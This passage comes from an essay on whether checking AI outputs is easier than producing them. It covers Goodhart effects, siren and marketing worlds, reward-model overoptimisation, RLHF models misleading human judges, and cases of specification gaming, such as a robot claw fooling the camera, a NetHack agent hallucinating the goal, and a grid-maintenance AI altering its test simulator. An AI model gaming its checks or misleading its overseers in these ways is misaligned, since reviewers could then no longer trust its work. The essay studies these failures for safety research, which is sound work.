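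The theoretical gap between finding and checking is therefore narrower than experts had thought, but only for enormous problems, and the time needed to check a guest list is unchanged. For a million guests, log log n / √log n is about 0.97 (using logarithms to base 2), so the algorithm would take about 2^(0.97n) steps even before counting the constant hidden by the O. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), using OpenAI's own settings, that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, for which the best known method still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps.

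Finding has become easier in practice for other reasons. Programs called SAT solvers often handle real problems with far more than 100 variables, because real problems tend to have structure that the worst cases lack. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the new algorithm will never beat the technique these solvers use. He also says that less than five years earlier he had not imagined that AI would find proofs for him as well as fill in their details. He sees few remaining practical problems that would need P to equal NP. This progress makes optimisers stronger, but it does not help a judge whose problem has no quick test.

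### Programs that halt

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, objects that complexity theory cannot support a general claim about checking. Problems are in NP only if their solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP would show only that checking is easier than finding *among problems that are easy to check*. His *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) offers a counterexample. It is trivial to write a program that eventually halts, such as one that prints a word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

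The first commenter replied that a judge who can't tell whether a solution meets the request can reject it. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one of 6.0000001 inches, you don't need a precision instrument, because you can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, if you ask for a program that halts and get one that runs until it finds a contradiction in arithmetic, you can ask for a simpler program.

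Another commenter pointed out that Wentworth's generator never had to support its claim. A generator that knows why its program halts can supply the reason, and the judge can reject any program whose reason is too hard to follow. Another example from the discussion shows how much the reason can matter. Anybody with a computer can multiply two very large secret primes. It is very hard to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors, but easy once you are told the primes.

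A more technical reply is that checking can't be harder than generating if the generator has to find a proof for every case that has one, since the checker could run the generator's method and see whether it produces a proof. Wentworth's generator had an easier job because it could pick any halting program, while the checker had to handle all of them. The reply is correct, but it would not help a person facing a superhuman optimiser, because the person would have to repeat the optimiser's whole search.

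The first two replies do help the judge, but they have drawbacks. A judge who rejects everything unproven also rejects good plans whose merits nobody can demonstrate. The optimiser must also have a reason it can give the judge. AlphaZero chose the moves in the grandmasters' puzzles because its network and its search scored them highly, and it took a team of researchers to extract anything teachable from that.

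Wentworth answered that checking becomes hard when somebody may be trying to fool the judge, because the check then has to work for every possible input. He argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. If they were put to death for missing one, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The first commenter replied that if authors faced the same penalty for a mistake, nobody would be competent to write papers either.

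The two came closest to agreement on computer security. The commenter granted that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security flaw, since an attacker can hide one anywhere and the defender therefore has to check all of the code. But once someone points to a flaw, others can usually confirm it quickly, and the commenter asked for a case where they couldn't. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such cases, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. The worry is reasonable, but as the commenter answered, people can still look for flaws that take 10 or 100 hours to confirm, and they can settle a disputed security flaw by attacking the program. The commenter had also looked at results from a contest for innocent-looking C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody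 pointed them out.

Confirming a flaw is different from showing that there are none. A third participant asked what people gain from an AI that keeps finding problems for them to fix if they cannot trust it when it finally reports that everything is fine. Each repair improves the code, but the judge cannot tell the last repair from the earlier ones.

### Sudoku, essays and diets

Outside mathematics, whether checking is easier than finding depends on the task. AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking all the facts in an essay can take longer than writing it, and finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is healthy would take years, though proposing it takes a second.

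People can also make checking easier by preparing in advance. An answer key makes a mathematics competition trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases lets a programmer check code without reading it. This preparation takes skill, and it has to cover whatever could go wrong. A layperson who sees the photographs load on a website like Instagram cannot see whether the site is leaking their passwords, although Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify that such a site works properly.

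Even professionals sometimes give up on checking proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow says he never fully understood some of the best-known proofs in his own field and had to trust their authors and other readers. As a graduate student he checked every step of one manuscript, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing." It is encouraging for a human judge that he could verify a proof without understanding it, but doing so took him many hours, and every step was written down.

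Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task's results are to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do the task. The easiest tasks to train on have answers that everyone agrees on and that a computer can check in seconds, many at a time. If he is right, AI will improve fastest at tasks for which judges already have good tests, and it will be harder to train to make plans whose results take years to appear. But people may still ask an AI trained on easily checked tasks to make such plans, and judges will then have much less evidence to evaluate them with.

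### Yudkowsky's argument and Christiano's reply

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, denies that people could check the plans that matter most. Items 28 to 30 amount to this argument:

1. An AI that is smarter than people in some domain searches options that they do not, so they cannot foresee all its options or check every possibility it considers.
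2. Its outputs take effect through the real world, which people only partly understand, so they cannot tell by inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good.
3. Preventing everybody else from building a deadly AI would take some very powerful action, which Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act. People cannot perform one today, so the plan would have to rely on things that the AI had worked out and they had not.
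4. People who don't know those things cannot work out all the results of the plan.

He concludes that no plan is both powerful enough to be a pivotal act and checkable by people before they use it.

The first premise is mostly about prediction, and people can often evaluate a plan they could not have predicted. The fourth does not follow from the third if the AI can explain to people what it has worked out, as a mathematical analysis explained Krenn's entanglement experiment. Yudkowsky replies that an AI whose plans you could completely follow in advance would be much weaker than humans in that domain. He adds that you could not follow all the effects of a plan even if it came from a person as clever as you who was trying to fool you. This is persuasive about deception, but nobody knows "all the results" of building a bridge either, and engineers need only exclude the disastrous ones. Yudkowsky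 does not require certainty himself, since elsewhere in the list he would settle for an AI that performed such a task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, responds in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the claim is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He argues that it doesn't match practical experience in research and development, where verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". For example, an engineer who could never design a new chip can measure how fast it runs, and a physicist can test a theory that only a genius could have invented.

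In these examples, though, people check mainly by trying things out. Yudkowsky is concerned with plans that people have to judge before anyone carries them out, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Christiano agrees that some things have to go right on the first critical attempt, but thinks people can learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. He also rejects the third premise, as he expects AI to reduce the danger through many contributions, none of them pivotal alone. Smaller contributions are easier to test one at a time.

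In the same post, he also warns that an AI might tamper with sensors in ways people could not recognise even after examining its proposed actions for a very long time, and that some bad actions have no visible consequences for years. He and Yudkowsky therefore agree that people may be unable to check some plans, but they disagree about whether people will have to rely on such plans before they have better ways to judge them.

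### Fridges, air conditioners and contracted code

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Christiano to how easy each thinks it is to check other people's work. He considers things he has bought for his house, such as a keyboard, a water bottle and a fridge. If he researched one of them thoroughly, he expects he would find faults that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. For example, a badly placed screen gives him a sore neck, but only later, and finding the cause takes some investigation.

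He and Christiano had already argued about single-hose portable air conditioners. These blow air from the room out through the hose, and warm air comes in from outside to replace it. A buyer who holds a hand in front of the vent feels cold air, as the medieval householders in Yudkowsky's example would. The buyer may never learn that a two-hose model would have cooled the room better.

Wentworth's other example is a contractor who sends back a large piece of C code. The customer wants to know whether it does what they need and whether it has security holes. Software tools can prove that code meets an exact specification, but Wentworth thinks writing the specification is usually at least as much work as writing the code, even for customers who understand what they want. He expects the same trouble when people ask AI systems to do safety research. He thinks the work will have important faults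 because the people who commission it don't know what to look for.

Several readers objected that Wentworth was attacking the wrong claim, because checking can be easier than generation without being easy. For example, one can tell that a bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one. A commenter who shares Christiano's view said that hidden faults in a fridge would count against it only if building a better fridge from scratch were easier than noticing them. Another commenter, who thought Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano, said that Christiano does not consider checking generally easy and thinks it is hard to tell whether someone is good at their job.

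The objection is correct, but it makes the slogan much less useful to a judge. Comparing checking with finding helps people who could do the work themselves decide whether to delegate it. When only the optimiser could have found the plan, the judge has to decide whether to accept it, and that depends on how reliable the check is. If people needed a million years to find a safe plan and a thousand years to check one, checking would be a thousand times faster but would still take too long.

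Wentworth later argued more narrowly that even if most properties of an AI system are easy to check, people cannot safely delegate the job of securing any property that is both hard to check and necessary for survival. Such properties become the bottleneck, because people can delegate everything that is easy to check. This version does not depend on the quality of household goods, but it does require that at least one such property exists. His main candidate is whether the system is strategically deceiving people. A more optimistic commenter replied that people can detect some forms of strategic deception, and that finding the simpler ones would at least warn developers to stop and investigate.

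He also argued that most real problems, including choosing the best fridge, lie outside NP. Another reader thought this misleading. Problems outside NP can still have exact definitions, and a computer with unlimited time could solve many of them. But nobody can write down an exact test for which fridge best serves a person's long-term values, so extra computing power would not help. Similarly, Wentworth says he could not check a supposed proof that a certain fridge was best for him, because he could not tell whether its assumptions about his values were right.

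### Judges who are unsure, mistaken or misled

People who argue about whether checking is easy often have different judges in mind. One kind of judge knows that they cannot tell whether a plan is good. For example, a programmer who can't follow tangled code can ask its author to explain or simplify it. This judge is fairly safe as long as rejecting a plan does little harm, so the sand-pile reply works well in that case. It works badly if a rival will adopt the plan anyway, or if people are dying of a disease that the plan might cure.

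Other judges are confident but wrong. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found Kempe's honest mistake. A commenter on Wentworth's post thinks that a good code reviewer rarely misses faults this way, and that the damage is tolerable if the whole system can survive some errors. For ordinary work, organisations can measure how often reviewers miss faults by re-examining a sample of accepted proposals, and then decide how much checking to pay for. This gives them a rough bound, but a poor one for errors too rare or too well hidden for the second examination to catch.

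That error rate may be far too low for proposals selected because they mislead the judge. A reviewer who misses one fault in a hundred will miss many more if the author has tried thousands of faults and kept the ones that reviewers miss. The author need not intend to deceive, since choosing whatever wins approval can have the same effect. Christiano's research and development examples and Wentworth's household goods come mostly from honest work, although manufacturers do compete for buyers' approval. Neither set can show how well people would judge proposals from a strong optimiser that had learned what they approve of.

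### HAWK

A recent case from cryptography supports both sides. HAWK is a method for signing digital documents so that recipients can check who sent them and whether anyone has altered them. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and was a candidate for a US standard. After HAWK had survived two years of expert review, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on it. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found the attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000 in usage costs. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For a 128-bit key, that would cut the work of breaking it from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴, which is 18 billion billion times less. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic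 published the attack.

The attack supports Christiano's side because it was much easier to check than to find. Two years of review had not found it, but people could confirm it once they saw it, and the designers, who had the most reason to dispute it, gave up their scheme. The designers may have seen the attack before Anthropic published it, so the check may have taken more than one day. The AI also improved human judgement by pointing out a flaw that people could then confirm themselves, which is how Christiano hopes people will supervise more capable systems.

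The review of HAWK can be read as supporting Wentworth's side. The reviewers had to judge whether HAWK was secure, and finding an attack could only show that it wasn't. The experts knew what to look for, had an exact description of the scheme and faced no designer trying to trick them, yet they missed the flaw. Most plans for changing the world would be harder to judge in all three respects. If an AI had designed HAWK, known about the attack and kept quiet, the same review would probably have missed it too.

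Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the reviewers' mistake did not become a disaster. Cryptographers know that they may overlook an attack, so they spend years trying to break a scheme before people depend on it. But the reviewers had no way to know when they had searched enough. Even now that experts know HAWK is too weak, they cannot prove that any of its rivals is strong enough. A complete proof that such a scheme is secure would also prove that P and NP differ, because if they were equal, its signatures could be forged in polynomial time.

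## How strong search exploits an imperfect judge

The reviewers missed HAWK's flaw even though nobody had chosen the design for its ability to mislead them. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered a harder case in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014). In his scenario, judges choose among possible futures that a machine has selected from a vast number, and they are likely to overrate the futures it selects.

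### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong begins with an evil superintelligence that people have managed to confine. It can only design future worlds and show them to inspectors, with instructions for bringing each one about. It does this honestly and the instructions always work, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds. The argument then runs as follows:

1. People judge a world by their *inspection criteria*. These include their values, the places they think of looking, the statistics they ask for, how they follow up a first impression and whatever tricks they have for finding out what is really going on.
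2. A whole future is far more complicated than any such criteria, so there is plenty of room in it for things the inspectors will not find.
3. Some possible futures therefore pass inspection superbly while hiding something terrible. Armstrong calls these *siren worlds*.
4. Siren worlds are possible whether or not anybody designs them. The evil machine only makes them easier to imagine, and a search through all possible worlds would come across them without it.

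Inspecting an outcome for longer may not help. Armstrong describes a siren world that seems complicated and wrong at first but hints at something intriguing. As the inspector studies it, they find confirmation of things they had half believed about what makes a life good and an answer to each doubt as it arises, and they could continue for years, feeling wiser all the time.

A search for the best-rated world picks whichever one is best at winning approval, which Armstrong calls a *marketing world*. Nobody needs to have hidden anything in it. He grants that good worlds should greatly outnumber siren worlds, since it should be easier to make people happy than to make them miserable and also hide it, but the search does not pick at random from the attractive worlds. He imagines two superintelligences competing for an outside observer's rating. One looks after independent, happy people and mostly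 leaves them alone, while the other runs a population of puppets that it can make do or appear to feel anything. The puppets will probably get the higher rating, because happy people don't constantly declare their happiness to a possible observer.

Suppose the inspectors add a summary score, then an automated check, then a final look by a person. The search will favour worlds that pass all three. Armstrong concludes that adding checks cannot solve the problem, because the search criteria already include every method the inspectors use. This is right for an exhaustive search, which will find a deceptive world if even one remains. For a limited search, an extra check still helps if it removes many deceptive worlds and few good ones.

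A commenter asked how anyone could search through whole futures when no computer could simulate them. Armstrong replied that people might ask an AI to predict the consequences of its own plan, glance at the prediction, and approve or reject it. The people would see one future, and the AI would have done the searching.

### How many candidates to compare

Suppose a machine draws candidate plans at random. One in a million is acceptable, and one in a billion is bad but the judge rates it above every acceptable plan. The judge correctly rejects all the others.

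| Rule | Chance of an acceptable plan | Chance of a plan that fools the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Take the top-rated of 10 million | 99% | 1% |
| Take the top-rated of 10 billion | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| Take the first that passes | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The chance that N candidates include at least one that fools the judge is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)ᴺ. Ten million candidates contain about ten acceptable plans and usually no deceptive one. Ten billion contain about 10,000 acceptable plans and about ten deceptive ones, and the judge ranks every deceptive plan above all the acceptable ones. Searching a thousand times more candidates therefore raises the chance of choosing a deceptive plan from about 1% to nearly 100%, even with the same judge and the same mix of candidates.

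A judge who takes the first plan that passes will be fooled one time in 1,001, because there are 1,000 acceptable plans for every deceptive one. The judge has to look at about a million candidates on average, and it makes no difference how many more the machine could have produced. A commenter suggested taking the first passing plan, and Armstrong agreed that this was better than his own idea of rating a limited random sample and taking the highest-rated plan. With these numbers, the best sample size for Armstrong's method is about seven million, and the method still fails about 0.8 per cent of the time.

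Both rules are versions of *satisficing*, or settling for something good enough. Quantilisers develop the same idea by choosing at random from the top fraction of a trusted set of options. The drawback is that the judge gets an acceptable but ordinary plan, with no chance of an outstanding one.

Taking the first plan that passes also makes the judge more vulnerable to ordinary careless errors. Suppose the judge wrongly gives a middling but passing score to one bad plan in 100,000. The first plan to pass will then be bad about ten times in eleven. The top-rated plan of ten million would still be acceptable 99 per cent of the time, because acceptable plans score higher than these bad ones. Choosing the top-rated plan from a pool therefore protects the judge from common small errors, provided the pool isn't so large that it exposes the judge to rare large ones.

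The table assumes random draws, which nobody would use in practice because they rarely produce anything good. Suppose a company instead trains the generator to win the judge's approval. Training might make acceptable plans 100 times more common and deceptive ones 100,000 times more common, so that each kind makes up one in 10,000. The first plan to pass would then be deceptive half the time. The judge would have looked at only about 5,000 plans, but training would already have compared many more, and those also count towards the strength of the search the judge faces.

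Armstrong also suggests considering only realistic futures. Suppose people face 25 yes-or-no decisions, such as which of several AIs to switch on or which shares to buy. These lead to 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, possible worlds. At the rates in the table, there would be a 3 per cent chance that one of them fooled the judge. Armstrong expects the set to contain more acceptable worlds than a random set of the same size, because people choose decisions that they believe are important. He calls it "absolutely crucial" that none of the AIs is itself optimising for the inspectors' approval.

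A reader described how this condition could fail without anyone noticing. One of the decisions might be whether to invest in a small AI company that would, years later, use the money to build an AI with dangerous goals. That AI would have a reason to make its future attractive to the inspectors, because it will exist only if they choose that future. If they inspected each world by viewing a random spot on the Earth's surface, they might find a billboard with a persuasive argument for building the AI. Although the inspectors would have compared only 33.6 million worlds, one of those worlds would contain an optimiser much stronger than that search.

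### Value plus error

A judge usually rates candidates on a scale, and most of its mistakes are small. The *Goodhart effect* occurs when a measure that tracks value in ordinary cases stops tracking it once people select candidates that score highly on it. The saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target is named after the economist Charles Goodhart.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as U = V + X, where V is the candidate's true value and X is the judge's error. For part of the analysis, they assume that V and X are independent, so good and bad candidates are equally likely to be overrated. They then keep only candidates that score at least t and calculate how their average V changes as t rises.

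Suppose V and X both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. A score of 10 could come from five points of value and five of error, or from ten points of one and none of the other. The height of the bell curve is proportional to e^(−x²/2), so the even split is e²⁵, or about 72 billion, times likelier than either extreme. More generally, the expected value of a candidate with score u is

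E[V | U = u] = u × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²),

where σ_V and σ_X are the standard deviations of value and error. If the two are equal, half of any score is real. If the errors are spread twice as widely as the values, only a fifth is real. The winner disappoints the judge, but stronger selection still gives better winners.

The result can be very different with *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as they get larger. A marker who is usually a few points out has light-tailed errors, while one who is usually exact but now and then types several extra zeros has something closer to heavy-tailed errors. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an online post that grew into the paper, illustrates this by giving both value and error densities proportional to e^(−√|x|). Getting all the points from one source is then 3.7 times likelier than an even split for a score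 of 10, and 63 times likelier for a score of 100. A very high score is therefore nearly all value or nearly all error. If extreme errors are more common than extreme values, it is nearly always error.

Kwa and colleagues prove two results for the case where a candidate's true value V and the judge's error X are independent. If the errors are heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average value of the selected candidates approaches the average of all candidates as the score threshold t rises, so selecting for very high scores becomes little better than picking at random. If the errors have tails lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average value of the selected candidates grows without limit as t rises.

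Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard in AI training. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the trained model often gives answers that the original would rarely have given. With heavy-tailed scores, a model could behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally give an answer with an enormous score. Its average score could then be arbitrarily high while its KL divergence stayed close to zero.

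The paper calls this "catastrophic Goodhart". A reader of the post objected that ending up no better off than before isn't a catastrophe. A co-author replied that the independence assumption rules out anything worse than average, and that if an AI is powerful enough, an average plan might put the whole world into a random state.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two *reward models*, programs trained to predict how people will rate a piece of text. They used the models to score 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 passages written by a language model. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but both were small, and the researchers expect that real errors are not independent of value.

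When a judge's errors are not independent of true value, a more accurate judge can select worse candidates. Suppose true value follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The judge makes normally distributed errors about candidates within one standard deviation of the mean and rates all others perfectly. Under strong selection, nearly all the winners are ordinary candidates that the judge overrated, because it never overrates excellent ones. The true value of these winners is never above one. If the judge had made the same errors about every candidate, the winners' true value would have grown without limit as selection became stronger.

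### When the measure itself breaks down

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI safety, distinguishes several forms of the Goodhart effect. The independent-error model describes the *regressional* form, in which selecting for a high score selects for luck as well as quality. For the same reason, a student who comes top in one exam usually does a little worse in the next.

In the *extremal* form, the usual relation between score and value breaks down far outside ordinary experience. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives the example of a smile on a human-looking face, which is normally a sign of a happy person but would be no evidence of one in a world with far more dummies than people. In the *adversarial* form, somebody with other aims learns what the measure is and produces candidates that score well on it. Siren worlds are adversarial if somebody builds them, while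 marketing worlds can arise from the other two forms.

A judge who knows roughly how noisy the scores are can correct for regressional error by marking down every high score. This doesn't work for extremal error, because nobody has data from the region where the measure fails. An adversary can also adapt to any known discount. In a later exchange in the comments on *Siren worlds*, a reader asked Armstrong whether judges could handle the problem by carefully modelling their own uncertainty. He largely agreed, but thought some pressure against optimising might still be useful.

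*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses a case in which strong optimisation is worse than doing nothing. In it, an AI maintains the software for an electricity grid and scores higher for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. An incompetent AI would probably never get a change accepted, and random behaviour would do little harm.

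They prove a lower limit on how much information about people's wishes a score must contain if maximising it is to be safe. In the simplest version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the limit is

(1/p) × D,

where p is the chance that a given outcome is within the AI's reach. D measures, in bits, how far the required chance of safety exceeds the share of outcomes that are safe. Suppose 1 per cent of outcomes are safe, each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being reachable, and people want to be 99 per cent sure of a safe result. D is then about 6.5 bits, so the score must contain at least 6.5 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes, of information about which outcomes are safe. A person who says which of two options they prefer supplies at most one bit.

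The theorem assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues extend it to clusters of similar outcomes, but still assume that learning about one cluster reveals nothing about another. In reality, people who dislike one kind of blackout dislike most kinds, and a language model has already learned a lot about what people want from its training text. The theorem gives a good reason to distrust a short list of rules, but it doesn't show how much a real system would have to learn.

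Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, however little information a score can contain, people can choose a score and a limited amount of optimisation that together give better results than uninformed behaviour. For example, stopping a search at ten million plans can give better results than continuing to ten billion.

### Overoptimised reward models

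Developers encounter the Goodhart effect when they train language models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that get high scores from the reward model.

In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of stronger optimisation by using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training proxy models on its choices. As they optimised harder against a proxy, the gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then fell. They found no clear rule for how the turning point depends on the amount of data.

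Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for such a rule. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 choices made by a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They then used each proxy to select the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and found the number of candidate answers at which the gold score peaked.

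The peak rose with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. With noise-free data, this rule accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. The researchers had derived it from a simple model in which the gain over an unselected answer is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the chance that a given answer in the data is relevant to a new prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so searching harder than the data can support doesn't help. More data helps, but very slowly. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

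The experiment treated the gold model's scores as correct by definition, so it measured how well a proxy imitates a judge, not how accurate the judge is. In real training, people take the gold model's place. If they consistently prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, training the reward model on more of their comparisons will make it score those answers higher too.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that overoptimisation persists in methods that train no separate reward model and in simple selection among finished answers. It concludes that optimisation "systematically forces" models towards whatever the evaluator cannot detect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, however, that if a judge overrates every answer by the same amount, the answer it scores highest is still the best. It also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues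 in which optimisation could make true quality rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

The outcome therefore depends on which candidates the judge's errors favour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a case in which an automated change to a prompt raised a model's score for matching the expected explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt had led the model to imitate the expected wording, and the model's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

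### People misled by trained models

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions about long stories and to solve programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. RLHF made the models more convincing but no more accurate. People's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted, rose by 24.1 per cent for the stories and 18.3 per cent for the programs.

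A later examination of the code casts doubt on how far this applies to normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), found that in the story task the reward model was not given the story. The language model was given only the beginning, which in 86 to 88 per cent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could only reward answers for sounding plausible.

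Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the story task with a newer model that could read whole stories, and let the reward model read them too. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50 per cent. They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming task. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

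The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it is still relevant to superhuman plans. A judge who cannot see the story is like a person who cannot follow a plan and must judge it by how convincing it sounds. The comparison is imperfect because a superhuman planner would often know the right answer, while this model mostly had to guess. The rerun suggests that when the judge can check the facts and the model can find them, training may reward honesty more than persuasion. Nobody has yet shown how far this holds when the facts are too difficult for the judge.

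### Tests passed in unforeseen ways

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the researchers who built them. In one, researchers trained a simulated robot claw to grasp an object by having people watch short video clips and choose the ones that looked closer to success. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding the object. People could not tell from a single camera angle how far away the object was, even though they knew what grasping was. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

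Researchers trained an AI to play NetHack, a computer game set in a dungeon full of monsters. Its task was to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives at least four levels down. It was credited with success in 40 per cent of attempts, far more than any earlier method, but when the researchers watched the games, they found that it never left the first level. Instead, it killed and ate a yellow mould, which makes the player hallucinate, so that nearby monsters keep changing their appearance. When one of them looked like the Oracle, the program that checked for success accepted it.

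Earlier algorithms trained in the same environment had not found this trick. The researchers suspect that theirs found it because it explored better, guided by a language model's judgements of what counts as progress in the game. If so, a test may have worked well for years only because no optimiser was strong enough to find its weakness.

Repairs can also lead to new exploits. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to grab a wall and run away with it forever because the playing area had no edge. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. Later the hiders learned to remove ramps from the game by pushing them through the new walls at just the right angle, and the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes to get into the hiders' shelters. Each repair stopped the behaviour it targeted, but the researchers could repair only the exploits they had seen.

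Dharna and colleagues chose these cases because they were surprising, so the cases cannot show how often such exploits happen. The collection can also include only exploits that somebody eventually noticed, usually by watching what the AI did instead of looking at its score. Watching was easy with a claw or a video game, but it would be much harder with a plan whose effects take decades to appear.

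### Do good things come together?

A commenter on *Siren worlds* thought marketing worlds implausible because the things we value are "fundamentally interconnected". The commenter argued that if you asked only for a world with few abortions, you would probably also get less poverty, less sexism and fewer unwanted pregnancies. Similarly, someone who asks for a fast, efficient and durable car does not have to ask for an aerodynamic one, because a brick-shaped car that performed equally well would be harder to make. On this view, a free, educated and equal society that was full of crime would also be harder to create than one with little crime.

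Armstrong answered that there may be many worlds with a lot of both A and B, but the world with the most A may still have little B. The world with the fewest abortions might be one where nobody conceives, or one with no people. The commenter then narrowed the request to few abortions in liberal societies where anyone can freely have one. Armstrong replied that a marketing world maximises how persuasive it is to the inspectors, not any of the goods on their list. Whenever real liberty would make people look less free or happy, the AI would remove the liberty and keep the appearance of it. He expected that the AI would usually have total but discreet control of such a world.

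The commenter objected that people could include liberty in the request, which would rule out total control. Armstrong challenged the commenter to define liberty in code. The need for a definition is less of an obstacle now than in 2014, because language models can use the word about as well as most people. But a search can exploit a model's rating of how free a society looks, just as it can exploit any other score.

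The car example works because a fast car really has to go fast. Ratings that depend on an inspection can more easily diverge from what they are meant to measure. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The engineers found it easier to satisfy the test than to build a clean engine that met their other targets.

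In Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's mathematical model, people value several things, and increasing any of them uses up limited resources. An optimiser whose score includes only some of these things sacrifices the rest. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* pointed out that the model wrongly assumes that nothing improves two things at once. Clean water, for example, makes people both healthier and richer. The assumption is more reasonable for a very strong optimiser, which will already have made the improvements that require no sacrifice and can raise its score further only by giving something up.

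Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that outcomes are fairly good if people can optimise gradually and keep changing which goods the score includes. But people have to notice which goods are getting worse, and a marketing world would hide this.

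## Requiring that designed outcomes be comprehensible

If people may not notice what a plan sacrifices, an obvious precaution is a *comprehensibility constraint*, a rule that lets the optimiser propose only plans or outcomes that people can understand or could have devised themselves. At least five different rules fit this description, and strong search defeats some of them much more easily than others.

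### Five rules

Suppose a city asks an optimiser to redesign its water supply, and a panel of engineers has to approve the plan.

- Under the *explanation rule*, the optimiser must explain its plan until the panel is satisfied that it understands.
- Under the *effects rule*, the panel must be able to work out the plan's important effects within a time T. The engineers need not know why a new filter works, as long as they can work out what it will do to the water, the river and people's bills.
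- Under the *devisability rule*, the plan must be one that the panel could have produced within T and recognised as worth choosing.
- Under the *resemblance rule*, the plan must be something that human engineers would be reasonably likely to do, going by what they have done before.
- Under the *foresight rule*, somebody must approve each step because they predict that it will help, without waiting to see how it turns out.

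All five rules are meant to stop the panel from accepting a plan whose harms it has missed. A rule fails if the optimiser can follow its wording and the panel still misses the harms.

### Selecting for the feeling of understanding

The main argument against such rules runs as follows:

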